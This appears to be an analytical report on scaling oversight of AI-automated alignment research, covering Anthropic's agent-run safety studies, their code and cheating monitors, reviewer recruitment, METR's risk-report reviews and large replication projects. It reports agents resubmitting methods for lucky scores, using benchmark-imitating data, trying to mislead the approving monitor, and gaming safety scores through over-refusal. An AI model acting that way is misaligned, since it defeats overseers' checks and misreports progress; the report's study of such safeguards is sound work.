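Old benchmarks still worked partly because the models in the main study were small, with two to seven billion parameters. The team used a benchmark only if the untrained model scored between 5% and 90% on it, since a higher score leaves little room for improvement and a lower one may mean the model can't do the task at all. Chen and colleagues note that people have to choose benchmarks again for each model, because the tasks are easier for stronger models.

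The hidden benchmarks were held out and the agents' briefing never mentioned them, but they came from public sources, so Claude could have seen them in training. For power seeking and privacy, the hidden test was another part of a benchmark the agents were already optimising for, which makes it a weaker check on whether a method works more widely.

### Safeguards built for the study

The team still had to decide which inherited benchmarks to trust. For each candidate, they read about 25 examples and 25 model responses. They checked that the labels were correct, that the responses showed the intended behaviour rather than a misunderstanding of the task, that the benchmark differed from other benchmarks testing for the same failure, and that it ran in about half an hour.

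Reading a sample like this catches a badly broken benchmark but can miss a slightly faulty one. The benchmarks had about 200 test items on average. If 5% of the labels were wrong, a random sample of 25 would contain no errors about a quarter of the time. One person could read 50 items for each of 28 sources, or 1,400 items in total, in a little over a working week, assuming two minutes per item.

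Four safeguards protected the scores from the agents:

- **Code monitor:** before each training run, a copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read the code. It rejected methods that used benchmark data, copied behaviour from the agent or another frontier model, or used a larger model to generate data. This catches a method that gets its score from a forbidden source.
- **Frozen method papers:** the agent had to describe its method before seeing any results, and nobody could change the description afterwards. This stops an agent from inventing a justification for whatever happened to work. A second monitor compared the paper with the code, to catch descriptions that were false or left out something important.
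- **Isolated data:** the hidden test data sat under a separate user account that the agents had no permission to read. The evaluator returned only overall scores, so the agents couldn't look up test items.
- **Several benchmarks at once:** the geometric mean catches methods that exploit the quirks of one test.

When a team of agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, their best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but it widened the gap by 12% on a second and closed only 2% on a third. It also closed 69% on InjecAgent, the benchmark that the main study kept hidden, so testing on InjecAgent alone would have missed the failures elsewhere. In a larger trial on jailbreaks, agents again improved results on whichever benchmark they were working on, with almost no average gain on the ones they hadn't seen.

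The check on general abilities was loose, rejecting a method only if the evidence of damage was statistically clear. With 200 or 300 questions per test, that meant a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues accept that the check rules out a collapse in a model's abilities but doesn't show that they are unchanged.

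The team needed additional checks when agents worked on all ten failures at once. The easiest way for a model to look safe is to refuse more requests, including harmless ones. In a week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring submission closed 48% of the gap but caused too many refusals, and the best one that passed every check closed 22%. Of the 73 rejected submissions, 69 failed for over-refusal. The 48% method would have won if the researchers had not thought of this shortcut in advance.

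Even when a benchmark is valid, the methods that rank highest on it may be little better than middling ones. On prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7 out of 10 on the Petri audit, where lower is safer. A middling method brought this down to 2.5, and the winner to 2.1. On deception, the winner did no better than a middling method, and one of the lowest-ranked methods made the model measurably worse despite a positive benchmark score. The team audited only four methods for each failure, so the pattern is tentative.

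### How often the agents cheated

After the runs, another monitor searched the agents' full records, including their written reasoning, for signs of cheating. It split each record into chunks, scored each chunk for suspicion from 1 to 5, and flagged any record with a chunk that scored 4 or above. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the flagged records in full.

This process found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the monitor that approved proposals. Some cases fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

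The 2.4% includes only what the monitor caught. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. It warns that future models may not. Claude models did the research, approved the code, judged the audits and looked for cheating, so they may share blind spots. One could measure how much the monitor misses by running it on a human-verified result set, meaning records in which people have already identified every case of cheating.

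### What the studies show about lead times

The safeguards seem to have been quick to build. The second study was published four and a half months after the first and acted on its main lessons. Some of the work may have started before April, so that interval is only a rough guide to the build time. But most of the safeguards are software, and Claude did the monitoring.

The benchmarks' publication dates show that the study could draw on about three years of work by many separate groups, most of whom were not building tests for automated researchers. The dates don't show how long each benchmark took to make, and one published in February 2024 may have taken only a few months. If Anthropic had needed all of them from scratch, several teams could have worked in parallel, but they would first have had to know which failures to measure and how.

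The April team deliberately chose a problem with a single objective score, and the August team chose failures that already had benchmarks, so neither study can show how long it takes to build a test for a problem nobody yet knows how to measure. Both left out the conceptual work that Carlsmith worries about most, and any failure too new or rare for anyone to have written a test for it. Building tests for less measurable problems may take much longer.

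Some tests will also be slow to run. The agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about 30 minutes of training. Chen and colleagues expect that harder failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. Faster agents would not shorten those runs much if the behaviour takes days to appear.

They suggest that AI could help by turning a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. If that works, it would shorten the time between discovering a failure and measuring it. But someone would still have to notice the failure and judge whether the new test captures it. People would also have to understand the methods that agents find. In April, Wen and colleagues said that understanding the methods took them far less time than inventing them would have, but by August the agents were producing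 far more methods than people could check by rerunning them.

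## Expert reviewers and how fast a pool can grow

Rerunning a method is the easier part of checking it. A reviewer also has to judge whether the method works for the stated reason and whether it would work on a different model. A pool of reviewers who can do this may grow within months if the recruits already work in related fields and only need persuading to join, but it takes years if someone has to train them.

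### How AAAI tripled its committee

AAAI-26, an artificial intelligence conference held in Singapore in January 2026, shows how fast organisers can recruit reviewers. AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, where volunteers review the papers. Submissions rose from 15,532 the previous time to 30,948, according to AAAI (2026), the association that runs the conference. The organisers nearly tripled the review committee, to more than 28,000 people. About 26,000 were ordinary reviewers. Another 2,000 senior members and 500 area chairs compared the reviews and recommended which papers to accept.

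The organisers could draw reviewers from the more than 75,000 people who, according to AAAI's conference proceedings, had written the submissions. They also saved reviewers' time by working in two phases. Each paper got at least two human reviews, and only papers that survived the first phase got more. For the 22,977 papers that entered full review, the first phase required about 46,000 reviews, or just under two per ordinary member.

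Much of the work was administrative. In *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference*, Jenkins and Taylor (2026) say that colleagues built a system for matching papers to suitable reviewers, as well as custom software because existing tools could not handle the volume. The two programme chairs met paid staff every day and struggled to keep up with authors' emails. They concluded that researchers can no longer run such a conference in their spare time.

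If the old committee had about 10,000 members, at least 18,000 members of the new one, nearly two-thirds, had not served the year before. Many had probably reviewed for other conferences. AAAI tripled its committee by recruiting people whom universities and companies had already trained in machine learning over many years.

### Whether the reviews were any good

Rapid recruitment can lower standards. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, warn that growth forces conferences to recruit "an ever-wider pool of potentially less experienced reviewers" and to give them less time. They surveyed AAAI-26 authors and committee members about human reviews and about the AI review that every paper also received. Thoroughness ratings varied more for the human reviews than for the AI ones. The survey covered only one year's reviews, so it cannot show whether they were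 worse than the year before.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote 21% of the reviews in full at ICLR 2026, another leading machine-learning conference. The estimate came from Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text. It scanned about 76,000 reviews, so the figure corresponds to roughly 16,000. Detection software can make mistakes, and an AI-written review is not necessarily wrong. But an editor who thinks three people have read a paper may have two reviews from people and one from a chatbot. If several reviewers use the same model, their reviews may share its mistakes.

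Reviewers also miss errors that are easy to check. According to Naito, about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at the major AI conference NeurIPS and at the security conference USENIX Security contained at least two references that AI had probably invented.

NeurIPS has twice measured how much its reviewers agree. In 2014 the organisers sent 166 papers to two independent committees, which disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them (26%). Each committee accepted about 22.5% of the papers. Two committees choosing at random at that rate would have disagreed on about 35% (2 × 0.225 × 0.775), so the real committees did only moderately better than chance. Each committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted.

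The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, and about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if the review process had been run again. Submissions had grown more than fivefold since 2014, yet agreement was no worse. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to enlarge a reviewer pool, but that growth was about 27% a year, far slower than AAAI's.

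Conference reviewers judge novelty and interest as well as correctness, and they may agree more often about correctness than about the other two. But agreement doesn't prove accuracy, since two committees can make the same mistake. The NeurIPS results are a reason to test alignment reviewers on questions with known answers before relying on them, however many there are.

### How many people alignment can draw on

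The alignment field has no reserve of potential reviewers like AAAI's. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field's size on the forum LessWrong, estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, which includes alignment, in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. AAAI's committee was more than forty times as large as his 2025 estimate.

Doubling in three years means growth of about 26% a year. It also means that at least half the people in the field in 2025 had worked in it for three years or less. The 28 safety researchers who supplied ideas for Anthropic's August study fit this pattern, with an average of 2.5 years of experience.

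Many newcomers enter the field through short research programmes. The best known, MATS in Berkeley, California, pairs them with experienced mentors. Its main phase lasts ten to twelve weeks, and many participants then stay on for another six months or more. MATS trained roughly 450 people between late 2021 and the end of 2025. It reports that its participants have produced more than 150 publications and that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety. LASR Labs in London puts people into teams of three or four, and each team writes a paper in thirteen weeks. ARENA, also in London, spends about five weeks teaching the programming skills that such work requires.

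Someone who already knows machine learning can produce a first paper within three to twelve months of entering the field. But a mentor has usually chosen or shaped the question and can notice when the experiment goes wrong. A reviewer has to notice such problems without help.

It is harder to say how long independent judgement takes to develop. An American doctorate in computer science, which aims to produce independent researchers, typically takes five or six years. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who has mentored many MATS participants, says a sense for good research develops slowly because feedback is slow. A programmer finds out within minutes whether code runs, but a researcher may wait months to find out whether a project was worth doing. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein similarly concluded in 2009 that people develop reliable expert intuition only in settings that are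 regular enough to learn from and provide feedback on their judgements.

By that standard, some parts of alignment research are poor places to learn reviewing. A reviewer who wrongly accepts a coding result may find out within a week, but one who wrongly accepts an argument that a model is not scheming may find out only when the model does harm, or never. In those areas, more years of experience would make reviewers more confident but not much more accurate.

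### What METR needed to review a risk report

METR's recent work with Anthropic shows what reviewing a safety assessment involves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the catastrophic risks from its models. It is 186 pages long, according to the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. Its section on misalignment makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from any such misalignment. To judge all eight, a team has to understand capability tests, training methods, the monitoring of AI agents and computer security.

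In October, three METR researchers reviewed the section of Anthropic's Risk Report on misalignment in high-stakes settings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) calls the review "relatively lightweight" because the researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage, but removed nothing.

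They thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than the company's safeguards or alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

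Jurkovic and colleagues relied on the company's own account, so they could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusions but could not check the evidence at its source. Their main reason for agreeing will also stop applying as models become more capable, and reviewers will then have to rely more on the safeguards and alignment evidence that these three found inadequate.

A second METR team, which assessed how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, had much more access. It held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

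The team also reviewed the risk report's section on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Extra access did not remove the need for judgement. METR notes that much of the confidential evidence on acceleration had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to put it together.

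METR built up to this level of access over about a year. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), published in October 2025, Anthropic provided an unredacted draft, internal materials, written answers and interviews with staff. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic again shared the full text in March, along with other materials. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which drew on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions, METR judged that the relevant part of the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion.

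In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff now had almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team, along with company computers and desks. Anthropic has no veto over their published risk analysis, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). A company could grant such access in a week if it wanted to, so the year this took is not a natural minimum. But it is the only example here of how long a developer and an outside reviewer took, and more capable AI would not obviously have made Anthropic trust METR sooner.

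Confidentiality also prevents trainees from learning from what reviewers saw. For example, Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's report on acceleration to avoid helping other AI developers. That reason is understandable, but the redactions also withhold the material from trainees.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks there is a more basic problem than access. Financial auditors can compare a company's accounts with agreed standards, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. She argues that companies do not yet make structured claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or refute. Until they do, outsiders will have to rely heavily on the reviewers' personal judgement.

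### Why errors in AI-written research are harder to catch

Reviewers who are good at judging human research may do worse with research by AI agents. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons.

The first is optimisation pressure, which means that training an agent on human approval tends to leave the mistakes that people overlook. If people systematically misjudge some kind of task, this training teaches the agent to misjudge it in the same way.

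Agents also make mistakes that people would not. In one of the paper's examples, an agent tests whether a model is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not think to look for it. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so they may work out a test's purpose from details that no person would notice.

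Agents' errors are also more likely to be related, because copies of one model share the same weights and training data. A hundred papers by these copies may therefore contain far less independent evidence than a hundred by different research groups. Some connections between papers are obvious, such as a shared technique, but others appear only across a group of papers in which no two seem related.

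The volume of research makes this worse. A safety assessment that cites thousands of AI-written results has many more possible connections, and reviewers short of time tend to trust the AI. They could save time by reading only a sample of the most important papers, but if an agent picks the sample, they have to trust its judgement about what matters.

Finally, the solution to a hard alignment problem may rest on an argument that human reviewers cannot follow, however diligent they are. The argument might use unfamiliar concepts or depend on patterns that a model has learned from more data than anyone could read.

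Current models do not yet pose all five problems in full, but the list implies that a good reviewer needs more than knowledge of the subject. Reviewers have to know how developers trained the agent and what that training rewarded, since this indicates where its errors are likely to be. They have to look for mistakes that no colleague has made, trace the assumptions that many papers share, and question whether a score measures what its name suggests. They also have to be willing to say when they can't follow an argument, even if it looks impressive and a deadline is near.

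Senior scientists have had little practice at some of this work, so their lead over newcomers is slightly smaller. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a set of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. They suggest it as a way to study which errors escape detection, but it could also train reviewers, who would find out the same day what they had missed. This practice could train them faster than extra years of ordinary research would, at least for errors that someone knows how to plant.

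### A worked example

The figures in this example are assumptions chosen to show how slowly a pool responds, not estimates of the real one. The pool starts with 200 qualified reviewers and nobody in training, and 10% of the reviewers leave each year. From now on, 100 trainees start each year, and all of them finish after three years.

If R is the number of reviewers at the end of a year and G is the number who finish training that year, then

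R(next year) = 0.9 × R(this year) + G

For the first two years G is zero, so the pool falls to 180 and then to 162. In the third year it would fall to about 146, but the first 100 trainees finish and lift it to 246. It reaches 389 after five years. In the long run it levels off at 1,000, where 100 people leave and 100 arrive each year.

So if an expansion begins in December 2026, the pool has fewer reviewers at the end of 2028 than it had at the start. If the first trainees start two years later, the pool has 218 reviewers at the end of 2031 instead of 389.

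The example is optimistic in some ways. Its three-year training period is shorter than the five years assumed in the earlier comparison with AI speed-ups. If 10% of trainees also left each year, only 73 of each 100 would finish, and the pool would be 219 after three years. The example also leaves out the time reviewers spend teaching. By the third year there would be 300 trainees and 162 reviewers to teach them, or nearly two trainees each. MATS planned its summer 2026 programme around roughly 120 participants and 100 mentors, which suggests that good training takes a lot of experienced people's time. If each trainee took up a tenth of a reviewer's working time, teaching would use the equivalent of 30 full-time reviewers that year.

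The next table changes one assumption at a time. The last row adds 50 experienced researchers a year from other fields, who each need one year of training.

| Assumption | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 162 | 246 | 389 |
| Annual loss falls to 5% | 181 | 271 | 440 |
| Training takes two years | 262 | 336 | 462 |
| Intake doubles to 200 a year | 162 | 346 | 660 |
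| 50 experienced recruits a year as well | 257 | 381 | 594 |

Doubling the intake enlarges the pool the most over five years but has no effect by the end of 2028. Only shorter training and experienced recruits make the pool larger than 200 by then.

### Pay

Most scientific reviewers work unpaid, and some journals have tested whether paying them helps. The *Journal of Public Economics* ran an experiment with 1,500 reviewers, offering some of them $100 to return a report within four weeks. The payment made them faster but had little or no effect on whether they agreed to review or on the quality of their reports. The medical journal *Critical Care Medicine* later offered some reviewers $250 per review. About 53% of those offered payment agreed to review, compared with 48% of those offered nothing, and their reports arrived roughly a day earlier with no clear difference in quality.

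These payments are small next to a specialist's salary, and both trials paid for a report rather than a set number of hours. Paying for more time might have a larger effect. Naito cites evidence on American patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

Higher salaries could also keep experienced reviewers in the job. In the worked example, halving the annual loss of reviewers adds 51 after five years. But AI companies want the same people and can pay them a great deal, so a public body or charity may struggle to compete. Higher pay can also move a reviewer from one organisation to another without adding anyone to the field.

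### Recruits from other fields

AAAI's expansion worked because thousands of people already had most of the necessary skills. Alignment could similarly recruit reviewers from related fields, though on a smaller scale. Statisticians know how results can depend on shared assumptions, security researchers look for what an opponent has hidden, and experimental psychologists have long dealt with tests that don't measure what they are supposed to.

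Some evidence suggests that people with strong technical backgrounds can become productive quickly. Anthropic runs a fellowship that lasts a few months and does not require previous work in AI safety, and it reports that more than 80% of its first group produced papers. The company chose those fellows from many applicants and gave them mentors and computing power, so an average recruit would probably do less well. As with MATS, a paper written with a mentor is weak evidence that someone can judge other people's work without help.

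Recruits are most useful for the parts of a review that resemble their old jobs. Within weeks of joining, a statistician could check whether a difference between two scores is larger than chance would produce, but might need years to learn to judge whether an honesty test is informative about a more capable model. A pool that grows mainly by recruitment could therefore become good at crisp tasks but still have too few people for fuzzy ones.

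### AI assistance

The AAAI-26 trial is the largest test so far of AI reviews at a working conference. The system assessed each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in turn, ran code to check calculations, and criticised its own draft before finishing. It reviewed all 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under a dollar each. The organisers clearly labelled the AI reviews, did not let the system give scores or recommendations, and did not use it to replace any human reviewers.

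Survey respondents rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria. On a five-point scale, the AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher for spotting technical errors and 0.48 higher for thoroughness. They did worse at keeping minor problems in proportion and were somewhat more likely to contain technical errors. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, but 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said the AI review changed their view of the paper.

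These opinions come from people who chose to respond, and authors were more favourable than reviewers. Biswas and colleagues also planted flaws in published papers, and their system caught substantially more of them than a simple AI review did. This test is better evidence because the researchers knew which flaws they had planted, though they could plant only the kinds they thought of. Trials of AI-assisted replication teams also provide a check against known errors.

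AI can also help reviewers without replacing their judgement. At ICLR 2025, organisers ran a randomised trial in which an AI system commented on human reviews that were vague or mistaken. About 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews, and researchers who compared the versions blind found the revised ones more informative.

AI assistance would start to help at once, which no training programme can do. If it let each reviewer do 50% more work to the same standard, the 162 reviewers left after two years in the example would do the work of 243. Maintaining that standard would be difficult, because an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the agent that did the research, especially if both are versions of one model. People are also likely to check less carefully when the assistant is usually right.

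If the amount of research keeps growing, higher throughput only keeps reviewers from falling behind for a limited time. Naito calculates that when the load on reviewers grows by 30% a year, doubling their capacity gives them another 2.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.3) before they fall behind. The 30% is illustrative, and his model is about fields in which anyone can submit work, whereas an AI developer controls its own agents and could limit how many results it sends for review.

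### A small standing core

A permanent team of full-time reviewers avoids some of the delays. Its members can learn how a company trains its models, keep their security clearance between assessments, and compare this year's claims with last year's. METR's series of reviews is an example. AAAI also concluded that permanent staff are valuable, though its staff run the process and do not judge papers. At 28 person-weeks per assessment, a team of 20 people working 46 weeks a year could complete about 33 assessments a year. That would cover the most important safety decisions at several companies, but very little of the research behind them.

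Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at will, and the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would bar an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit.

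These ties have not stopped METR from publishing unwelcome conclusions, including its criticism of the February and August risk reports. Still, in a field of several hundred people, experts with no such ties are hard to find. A core group of reviewers from outside the field would be more independent but would take longer to train.

Members of a small group may also share a flawed assumption if they all learned from the same few mentors. Regularly giving outsiders the same access would help, but each would need both the skill and the developer's trust. A developer could begin vetting such people now, while they are still training.

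## Large human replication projects and the time they took

A set of human-verified results can show how good a reviewer is. The best evidence on how long such a set takes to build comes from three large replication projects in other sciences. The Center for Open Science, an American nonprofit that promotes openness in research, helped lead all three.

### Psychology, cancer biology and SCORE

The Reproducibility Project: Psychology began in November 2011 as unpaid work. One participant recalls a plan to repeat about 50 studies, in a comment on the online post *Funding the reproducibility crises as effective giving*. A year after it began, the project had 72 volunteers at 41 institutions, according to an early description, *An Open, Large-Scale, Collaborative Effort to Estimate the Reproducibility of Psychological Science*. By the deadline in December 2014, volunteers had begun 113 replications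 and finished 100.

Each team chose a 2008 paper from one of three leading journals and usually repeated its last experiment. The team asked the original authors for materials and comments, registered its plan publicly, and ran the study. A second analyst then redid the analysis. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reports that 97% of the original studies had statistically significant results, which chance alone would rarely produce, compared with 36% of the replications. The effects in the replications were on average about half as large as those in the original studies.

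The project needed little cash. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation gave $250,000 towards the experiments, or $2,500 for each one completed, and the volunteers gave their time. Teams could also avoid expensive studies, and many of the papers that no team picked needed brain scanners, macaques or other resources that few psychologists have.

In October 2013 the Center for Open Science (2013) announced $1.3 million to repeat key findings from 50 influential cancer biology papers. The list grew to 193 experiments from 53 papers, but the team completed only 50 experiments from 23 papers, as Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) explain in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*. Rodgers and Collings (2021) report in *What have we learned?* that 40% of replications succeeded on at least three of five criteria when the original paper had reported an effect, compared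 with 80% when it had reported no effect.

The third and largest project, SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), was designed from the start to test checkers. DARPA, the American military's research agency, wanted automated tools that could rate how much to trust claims in the social and behavioural sciences, and it needed real replications to test them against. *Can machines determine the credibility of research claims?* (Center for Open Science, 2019) describes a three-year agreement worth up to $7.6 million. The contracts database HigherGov shows the work running a year longer, to March 2023, and a total award of $6.8 million. The University of Melbourne (2019) announced up to $6.5 million more for its team, which collected experts' predictions. These figures don't include the other teams' funding.

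SCORE's staff extracted 7,066 claims by hand, according to the Center for Open Science's *Next steps for the SCORE project*. Its replication results appeared in April 2026 in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026). Of 1,500 eligible papers, teams started work on 198 and finished 164. Of those, 49% replicated by the usual test of statistical significance. *Nature* received the paper in March 2025, so review and publication took the last thirteen months.

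| | Psychology | Cancer biology | SCORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | November 2011 | October 2013 | February 2019 |
| Main results published | August 2015 | December 2021 | April 2026 |
| Time taken | 3 years 9 months | 8 years 2 months | 7 years 2 months |
| People | 270 authors | Core team and 48 laboratories | 865 researchers |
| Known cost | $250,000 plus donated time | $1.5 million plus project staff | $6.8 million for one team, up to $6.5 million for another |
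| Selected or started | 113 replications | 193 experiments, 53 papers | 198 papers |
| Completed | 100 replications | 50 experiments, 23 papers | 164 papers |
| Held up | 36% | 40% of positive effects | 49% |

The success rates can't be used to rank the three fields, because the projects chose studies in different ways and the cancer figure is based on a different standard. The projects' durations are easier to compare. All three took longer than the fifteen months left before OpenAI's March 2028 target for an automated researcher, and SCORE took more than seven years even with millions of dollars and hundreds of researchers.

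### Where the time went in the cancer project

Errington and colleagues recorded how long each stage took. The average paper took 197 weeks, or almost four years, from selection to an accepted report. The project as a whole took twice as long, partly because the team staggered the experiments.

| Stage | Average length | What AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing experiments, questioning the authors, writing the protocol | 30 weeks | Reading and drafting, but not the wait for authors to reply |
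| Agreeing the protocol with reviewers | 19 weeks | Little, since this is mostly human-bound |
| Obtaining and preparing materials | 12 weeks | Little in biology, most of it when the materials are code |
| Running the experiments | 90 weeks | Little in biology, much of it when the experiments are code |
| Analysing and writing up | 24 weeks | Most of it |
| Reviewing the results and settling disputes | 22 weeks | Little, since this is mostly human-bound |

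The first stage was slow because none of the 193 experiments was described fully enough to repeat. The team had to write to the original authors, who were extremely helpful for 26% of the experiments and unhelpful or silent for 32%. For 68% of the experiments, the team never obtained the data behind the published result.

Materials usually arrived quickly, but a few caused long delays. One laboratory agreed to share a plasmid (a small ring of DNA), but the legal agreement was still unfinished after more than a year, so the team made the plasmid itself.

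The experiments then often failed to work as described. Of the 76 the team started, 51 needed changes to a protocol that expert reviewers had already approved, and the team could make all the necessary changes in only 21 of them. In one study of brain tumours, the plan required at least 80% of the cells to carry a particular gene. The team tried new cells, new plasmids and the original authors' suggestions, but never reached 80% and gave up without testing the claim. Problems like this pushed the average cost per paper from a planned $25,000 to about $53,000.

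To limit disputes, the project had reviewers approve each plan before anyone knew the result, and the journal agreed to publish the result whatever it was. Reviewers still sometimes changed their minds. In a replication on Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, they raised no objection beforehand to using different cell lines from the original study. When the drug's effect turned out not to be statistically significant, they blamed the cell lines and asked the team to call the result inconclusive. The team listed the cell lines as a possible explanation but refused to relabel the result.

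By a rough calculation, if AI had done half of the first stage and all of the analysis and writing ten times as fast, the average paper would have taken 162 weeks instead of 197. The saving would have been only 18% because tumours would have grown no faster and reviewers would still have taken 41 weeks.

### What counts as a pass

Before a set of replications can supply known passes and failures, someone also has to decide what counts as a successful replication. Tyner and colleagues scored their replications in 13 ways, and the success rate ranged from 29% to 75%. The most lenient method pools the original and new data, which favours success because every original study had a positive result. The strictest counts a success only if the original effect lies within the replication's margin of error, so a replication can fail by finding a much larger effect. The psychology project's success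 rate also depended on the criterion, ranging from 36% to 68%.

Builders of a result set therefore need to choose the criterion before they see any outcomes. Some labels will still be wrong, because a true effect can fail to reappear by chance, and a wrong conclusion can pass if both studies use the same faulty measure, as Tyner and colleagues point out.

Wrong labels limit what a test can show. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, a perfect checker will agree with only 90% of them, and a checker that is right 90% of the time will agree with 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

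### Testing checkers against known outcomes

Testing a checker involves giving it the original studies without the replication outcomes and counting its false acceptances and false rejections. False acceptances are usually more dangerous in a safety assessment, but a checker that rejects everything has no false acceptances, so both counts matter.

SCORE tested whether people and AI systems could predict which claims would replicate. One group of people rated each claim after a structured discussion, and another traded on a prediction market. Their forecasts were right 76% and 78% of the time, respectively, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Guessing would have scored about 50%. The three AI systems could not distinguish claims that replicated from those that did not, as Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026)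 report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*. Their developers had plenty of human ratings but few actual replication outcomes, and designed the systems to predict what experts would think.

Newer systems have done better. In 2025 the Center for Open Science opened a public contest, using SCORE outcomes that it had not yet published as the secret answers. Each team's system gave every claim a probability p of replicating. The organisers scored it with the Brier score, which is the average of

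(p − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the claim replicated and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A system that answers 0.5 every time scores exactly 0.25 without knowing anything about the claims.

The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) reports that none of the ten teams in the first round scored below 0.25 on 132 claims. The organisers then released the answers for teams to train on. In the second round, all 15 teams scored below 0.25 on 130 new claims, according to the Center's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*. The organisers want scores consistently below 0.20 before they regard automated prediction as a workable way to evaluate research.

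The third round used 41 claims from a different project, on health behaviour, and only eight of 15 teams beat 0.25. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* suggests that the teams may have expected too many successes, because 52% and 55% of claims had replicated in the earlier rounds and only 46% did in this one. The systems still had some skill, since 61% of the claims they rated in the top fifth replicated, compared with 29% in the bottom fifth. With only 41 claims, the drop could also be partly chance, but a checker tested on one kind of research may not be as reliable on another.

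These systems made their forecasts from a short description of each claim and a few statistics. A reviewer of alignment research could also read the paper and run the code, so we can learn little from the contest about how well AI can review a whole study. It does show how quickly people can use a set of results once they have one. Teams had about six weeks to enter the second round, and the prizes totaled $33,750.

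*ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability* argues that such predictions are unlikely ever to be good enough for important decisions, because there are too few replications to learn from, research varies too much, and people would game any score that mattered. The second round weakens the first objection a little, since the systems improved after the organisers released more outcomes. The last objection is more serious for automated research, because an agent could try thousands of versions of a paper until the checker accepts one.

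The number of known failures limits how reliable a test can show a checker to be. A checker has to reject 29 false results in a row to show with 95% confidence that it accepts fewer than 10% of them (0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05), and about 300 in a row to show that it accepts fewer than 1%. If half of all results fail, these tests need sets of about 60 and 600 results. The three projects together completed 424 tests of individual experiments or claims, and roughly half failed, which is too few failures to show the 1% limit. A small set can still expose a bad checker fairly soon. Researchers can produce known failures with less effort by planting flaws on purpose.

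### Building a set for alignment research

None of the three projects covered machine learning. The computer scientist Edward Raff reported in 2019 that he had tried to reimplement 255 machine-learning papers without the original code and succeeded with about 64%. His results show whether one skilled person could get a method to work, not whether the paper's conclusions were right. No collection of alignment results on this scale is well known, though AI companies may have private ones.

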